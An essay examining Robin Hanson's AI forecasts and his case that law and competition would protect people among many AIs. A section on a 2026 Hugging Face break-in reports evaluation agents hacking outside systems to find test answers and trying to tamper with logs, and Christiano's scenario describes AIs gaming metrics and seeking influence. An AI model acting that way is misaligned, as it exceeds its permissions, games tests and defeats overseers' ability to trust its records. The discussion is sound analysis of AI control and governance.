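GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Critics of Hanson's extrapolation have argued that multiplying this by anything close to 10^56 gives far more computing than evolution needed to produce human brains. Computers will presumably stop improving long before that. Since their improvement helped drive past AI progress, the pace of that progress is then no guide to the next few centuries.

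Researchers in 2012 probably wouldn't have known how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computing power. But it would be hard for Hanson to argue in reply that computing was never the bottleneck, because he thought progress in algorithms mostly follows progress in hardware.

I think the more natural conclusion is that people's sense of "percent done" rises slowly at first and then quickly.

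An account that earns 10 percent a year takes about 24 years to grow tenfold, so once it reaches a tenth of its target, only about 24 years remain, however long it has been growing. Dividing the years so far by the fraction saved would give a badly wrong estimate of the total time.

If growth in computing does determine the rate of progress, then progress should also be measured against that growth rather than in years. Suppose each thousandfold increase does cover only 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI. At one such increase every twenty years, the remaining 95 percent would take 380 years. If companies spent enough to get one every five years, it would take 95 years.

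### Later forecasts, including Hanson's

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier since the poll. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds of machines that can do every task by 2060; in the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 response rate as 15 percent and warns against treating the forecasts as highly reliable.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, made its forecasts in April and May 2026. Members forecast when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI could outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)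 reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

Hanson's own median estimate for human-level AI was about 2150. He gave that date when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were still new, and added that he was "pretty sure" human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the next thirty years and would be happy to bet on it. By then he was making a different argument, which was that the world economy spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry about AI displacing people would be when that share was high.

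This is a better indicator than the poll because it is a measurement, but it may give little warning. A share that doubles every year grows from a tenth of a percent to more than half in about nine years, and it looks small for most of that time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* first cites an explosion in AI revenue as evidence, but it also includes AI's continuing difficulty running a business.

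In about 2023 Hanson found another reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Hanson expected falling fertility to make the population peak, perhaps in thirty years, after which the economy would shrink and innovation would nearly stop for centuries. Even an endless decline adds up to a finite amount of economic activity, so he could convert it into years of ordinary growth. Including the thirty years before the peak, he got about 58 to 92 years' worth, depending on how fast the population falls, and thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI in that time.

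On those assumptions, an AI that needs more than a century of ordinary innovation would arrive after the pause rather than in 2150. But the argument doesn't show that AI needs that much innovation. Someone who expects AI by 2050 can accept all of Hanson's demographic claims and keep that date. By the autumn of 2026, most new posts on Hanson's *Overcoming Bias* were about cultural drift and morality.

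### Language, video and robots by 2026

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was Video In Sentences Out, a system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges reviewed 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence, and judged that the sentence was true in 26.7 percent of them and described an important event in 7.9 percent. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", given how hard the problem is.

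General-purpose models now describe short everyday videos in fluent, mostly accurate paragraphs. Their scores aren't comparable with that 26.7 percent, because newer tests use different videos and usually include harder questions. But the field went from about one true sentence in four to this in fourteen years, which is faster than a few percent of the distance to human level per generation of researchers, on any ordinary understanding of that distance.

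The straight-line extrapolation fails most clearly for language. At Cardie's 20 percent, the most optimistic figure for a field that hadn't already reached human level, natural language processing would reach it in about 2093. At Kautz's 10 percent, it would do so in 2196, although he had also reported acceleration. Models in 2026 translate, summarize and answer questions about long documents about as well as competent people do, and these were central aims of the field as researchers saw it in 1993. The models still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't, so one could argue that language as a whole hasn't reached human level, but it would be hard to argue that it is still 67 years away.

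Models have also become much better at long tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the 2026 expert panel began its survey on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

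Mythos had nearly reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months to go. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored other forecasts of AI progress against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. Hanson's rule of discounting excitement about new demonstrations had served him well since the 1980s, but over this period it would have made his forecasts worse.

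Robotics looks more like what his respondents described. Robots have improved, but they still handle unfamiliar objects much less reliably than people do. Researchers seem to have noticed the difference between physical and mental work. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to be automated later than they had in 2016, and AI researchers to be automated earlier. Dollar's estimate of "under 1 percent" may have been too pessimistic, but it wasn't absurd.

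Slow progress in robotics does little to support the overall forecast, because human-level AI only has to match people at *mental* tasks. An AI could reach that level and still be unable to fold a shirt. The poll counted robotic grasping and language equally, and a median across fields ignores the possibility that a few may matter much more than the rest.

None of this proves that human-level AI is near, and Hanson's thirty years are far from over, but his method has failed. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and would no longer be relevant if the regime changed. By then the tools had been changing for several years, and four of the people he polled had told him that progress was speeding up.

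## Would law and competition protect people among many AIs, and should AIs count as descendants?

Hanson expected many AIs of similar power instead of one ruler, which AI researchers call a multipolar scenario. People would still have to live among machines that eventually surpassed them at almost everything. In 2009 he argued that people's safety would depend mostly on whether the AIs obeyed the same laws as people, and much less on what the AIs wanted.

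Hanson compared the problem to emigrating. Most people choosing a new country would want one that had work for them, sold what they liked at low prices and protected them from theft and violence. Few would choose a country because its inhabitants were weak and stupid, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values first. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about work but just as much about theft. Hanson thought people would begin as the AIs' trading partners and end up as something like pensioners, living on savings in a world they no longer ran.

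The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress, say, but was neutral about human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. Hanson answered in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) that Chalmers had given no reason to fear AIs beyond the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. Early humans feared strangers because they could keep the peace only with people like themselves, but contracts and treaties now work between people who share few values. Some people fear that their descendants will be outbid for scarce things by richer newcomers. Similar tastes make this worse, since newcomers who prefer mountains are less likely to bid up the price of a sea view. Hanson took war and theft more seriously, but thought commitments and monitoring prevent them better than sympathy does. He later added that AIs' values matter somewhat, but that people worry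 about them too much compared with institutions.

In the same post, he mentioned that cars left most horses unable to earn their keep. Horses had no savings, but Hanson thought modest savings and secure property could keep many human descendants alive. If the economy doubled every month, as he later estimated an AI economy might, and investments grew as fast, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But people without savings would get no returns, and if AIs bid up the price of land and energy equally fast, the $4 million would buy no more food than the $1,000 did.

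Hanson discussed the risk to people who own little in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), a later restatement of his views. He accepted that if AI suddenly took most jobs, most people might starve without enough charity. He proposed insurance that would pay out in that case from a worldwide portfolio of the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. People would have to buy it before they knew they needed it, so this is one precaution that can't be delayed.

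### When would AIs keep the law?

Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, at first doubted that law could protect people from much stronger machines. A powerful AI facing one person would gain from theft once the property was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the person might produce. She partly changed her mind when she considered many AIs at once. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so an AI would need a majority on its side before it could rob people.

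That majority is hard to assemble. Anyone the plotters approach may report them, and the more people they recruit, the more likely they are to get caught. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so members of the winning side have to fear being in the next minority to be robbed. Both obstacles would deter even AIs that care nothing for people.

Grace thought the protection would fail if everyone could see an obvious place for the law to stop. If AIs and people form two clearly separate groups, each AI can guess that the others will side with the AIs, so they don't need to risk conspiring. Robbing people might also look like a special case that sets no precedent for robbing other AIs. She therefore wanted many kinds of AI (including mixtures of human and machine), plenty of trade and friendship between AIs and people, and no separate legal system for either group.

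Her argument also depends on there being many independent parties. Three agents that together match everyone else's power can plot more easily than millions can. A million copies of one model might behave more like one agent than like a million, and a few companies supply most of the leading models in 2026. But a commenter on an essay about Hanson pointed out that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have no sense of themselves as a group.

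In another response comparing law with values, Grace argued that an AI that truly shared a person's values would be far better than one that merely traded with them. But an outsider can hardly check whether a cleverer mind has the right values, while it is easier to check whether it has followed a simple rule. People already treat companies this way. They can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but not whether its whole policy on breaks serves human values as well as possible. She made an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer has any say, in which case its values may matter most.

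### Many AIs and local failures

Hanson described this world more fully in *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017). Software does nearly every job, brain emulations never become feasible, no AI explosively improves itself, and peace mostly holds. Most programs have narrow tasks, as most machines do now, and the main dangers are that a program does its task badly or that an enemy seizes it. AI safety researchers worry about very effective systems that pursue the wrong goal, but Hanson thought this danger arose mainly in broad tasks such as investment, management and government. He expected people to take extra care with those tasks, and he expected the losses to fall mainly on those who relied on the system. Investors might lose their money, and citizens who let an AI direct their police might end up in jail.

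Hanson admitted that "local" failures would get larger as people coordinated on larger scales. He also thought wars and revolutions could come faster in a faster economy. An economy that doubles every month instead of every fifteen years grows 180 times as fast. If revolutions sped up by the same factor, a country that now has one every century would have one about every seven months. He thought shared law could leave people "at least modestly protected in the short run", and that they would be safer with allies who lived at the machines' speed.

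*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* adds that competition would help protect people. It argues that AIs will help and hurt people mostly through the roles they take over, such as employer, landlord or soldier. Competition already limits harm in these roles, since workers can leave bad employers and rival armies restrain each other. AIs would also compete with one another, and people would have AIs to advise them.

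A taxi firm replacing its failed scheduling AI is an easy case for Hanson's argument, but his comparison with human coups is harder to accept for an AI that runs an army. He granted that such an AI might do substantial damage before its government could starve it of supplies. A coup in a state with nuclear weapons endangers people everywhere, whether a human or an AI leads it. Human plotters need thousands of people to obey them, and some may refuse, whereas an AI that already operates the weapons needs far less cooperation.

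Liability insurance, his remedy for harm to bystanders, also has a limit. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance, which Hanson suggested in 2023, corrects this only if insurers can pay the full $10 trillion.

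### Clever agents and their employers

Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that needs no foom. Machine learning helps people pursue goals they can measure quickly, such as higher profits or fewer complaints about the police. It helps much less with goals they can't easily measure, such as making policies that improve society. At first the measures roughly match what people want. As AIs get better at improving the numbers, companies may profit by manipulating customers, and police may reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. Some systems may also come to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. Eventually many of them fail together and people can't regain control.

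Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists already study this kind of problem. They call someone who hires help the principal and the helper the agent. Agents can earn agency rents, which are extra gains they get because the principal cannot see everything they know and do. He expected AIs' rents to grow roughly in line with the value of their work, so people would lose more to their agents but also get more from them.

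The arithmetic supports Hanson's argument. If an agent produces 100 and keeps 10, the principal gets 90. If a better agent produces 200, the principal is worse off only if the agent keeps more than 110, or 55 percent. An agent that produces 1,000 would have to keep more than 91 percent to leave the principal worse off. Hanson knew of no research in which greater intelligence raised agents' rents that steeply. Even in the usual models, which assume that agents reason perfectly, rents are modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be better off choosing less capable ministers.

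Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with historical examples of child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that their results don't apply where institutions can't punish them. A commenter objected that advisers overthrow adult rulers too, so the examples are evidence against trusting clever agents only if children lose their thrones more often than adults do.

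Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then searched the economic literature and consulted specialists in contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out unpleasant surprises. The results often change when the assumptions do. Hanson was right that economists hadn't found smarter agents to be worse, but economists had barely studied the question.

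Hanson responded that people can complain about any theory's assumptions. He had claimed only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from ordinary agents should have to argue for it. That is reasonable, but pointing to a large gap in ability between principal and agent is such an argument.

The dispute was also partly about what AIs might do with their earnings. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story needs only ordinary rents. In his story, AIs accumulate what they earn, gain influence over the future, and may do their worst damage later. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who spends her pay on a gun and shoots her employer. Her pay may have been normal, so a model of agency rents would show nothing wrong. Hanson agreed that AIs might eventually control most capital. It would then matter whether rich AIs kept respecting people's property, but the research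 on agency assumes that contracts can be enforced.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent case gives some idea of what the law can do after an AI escapes control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's account that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to the test.

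Much of this fits Hanson's expectations. The damage was limited, people discovered it, and on November 16 California sued, alleging that OpenAI had tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. If that is true, competition hasn't yet given customers a safer lab to switch to.

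OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, since the agents also compromised parts of its research systems. Yet the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public. Customers and insurers can't factor undisclosed failures into the prices they pay or charge.

The fines might not deter much. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

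Detection after the fact also depends on the company's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. California alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry. Its complaint, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, accuses the company of "refusing to provide detailed information" about all the incidents it knew of.

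The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Companies would have to set this up before the next failure. Hanson's approach can work for accidents of this size if somebody keeps good records and outsiders can read them. It offers much less protection against a failure that people can't reverse or that leaves no court able to enforce a judgment.

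The agents' cooperation is also relevant to Grace's argument about majorities. Hundreds of them joined one attack, so counting each as an independent party would overstate how well they restrain each other. But they belonged to the same company and were taking related tests, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

### AIs as descendants

Even if the law keeps protecting people, they may gradually lose control of the world to AIs, as each generation has lost it to the next. Hanson's remark that this problem was "not obviously worth solving" rests on a prediction and a value judgment. He predicted that values would change a great deal, with or without AI, and that power would pass to those who held the new ones. He also judged that people today needn't try very hard to stop this change. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the change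 would be terrible.

Hanson had already made this prediction in 2009, when he compared people's future among AIs to retirement. He later granted that AIs could in principle have any values, but expected them at first to fill roles close to people's. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI was unlikely to destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would. By 2022 he was comparing worries about AI and value drift to worries about immigration, rebellious youth and gay marriage, and advising people with such worries to try to slow change in general.

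Hanson emphasized the word "descendants" more in his later restatements. In Quillette in 2023, he warned that enslaving AIs could lead to a revolt and poison relations with "our AI descendants". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argued that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace may rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive now could then come into conflict with more powerful human descendants who don't share their values.

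Most people who answered Hanson said they feared AIs more than human descendants because the descendants would still share far more of what people value. Hanson complained that they couldn't explain why. A fairly simple explanation is that children inherit a human brain and body, and the emotions and attachments that come with them, and cultures vary within those limits. AIs learn from human culture without having that biology, so nothing guarantees that they will stay within the same limits. Another commenter noticed that Hanson's comparison left out the possibility that all humans die, which doesn't happen when one generation replaces another.

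Hanson asked his critics how sure they were that human descendants in a rapidly changing culture would be less likely than AIs to kill their elders. In his view, legal punishment and social disapproval do more than kindness to stop workers today from robbing and killing the retired, and anyone who starts such a purge may become a later target. But workers also expect to grow old, so they gain from a rule that protects the old. An AI will never become human, but it may become obsolete, which would give it a reason to want outdated minds protected. That reason would extend to people only if the AI thought a rule that excluded them would endanger it too.

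The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, addressed Hanson's charge that people fear AIs mainly for being different. He thought Hanson inferred too quickly that AIs will have values like ours from the claim that they will fit into the human economy. He also thought Hanson assumed too readily that legal and social pressure would still protect people once AIs had most of the hard power.

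Carlsmith found the argument about generations more interesting. Hanson had suggested that people today should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of the future. Carlsmith replied that almost any being, even one that wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad of whatever process gave it its values. He preferred to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve after reflection. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

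Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reason did much to change values. In his view, the Greeks might hear every argument and still be horrified, and people today should expect to feel the same about their own successors. Carlsmith asked why anyone should welcome that, but he shared some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value and wanted alignment researchers to take it seriously.

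In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson later gave a more general reason to favor AIs. He argued that anything that carries on an earlier thing's features, through genes or culture, is literally its descendant, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants even when these are very different. He thought AIs were inheriting as much of human culture as they could. A commenter replied that people care about their children because of instincts and traditions that don't extend to AIs, and that broadening the definition of "descendant" gives people no reason to care about AIs too.
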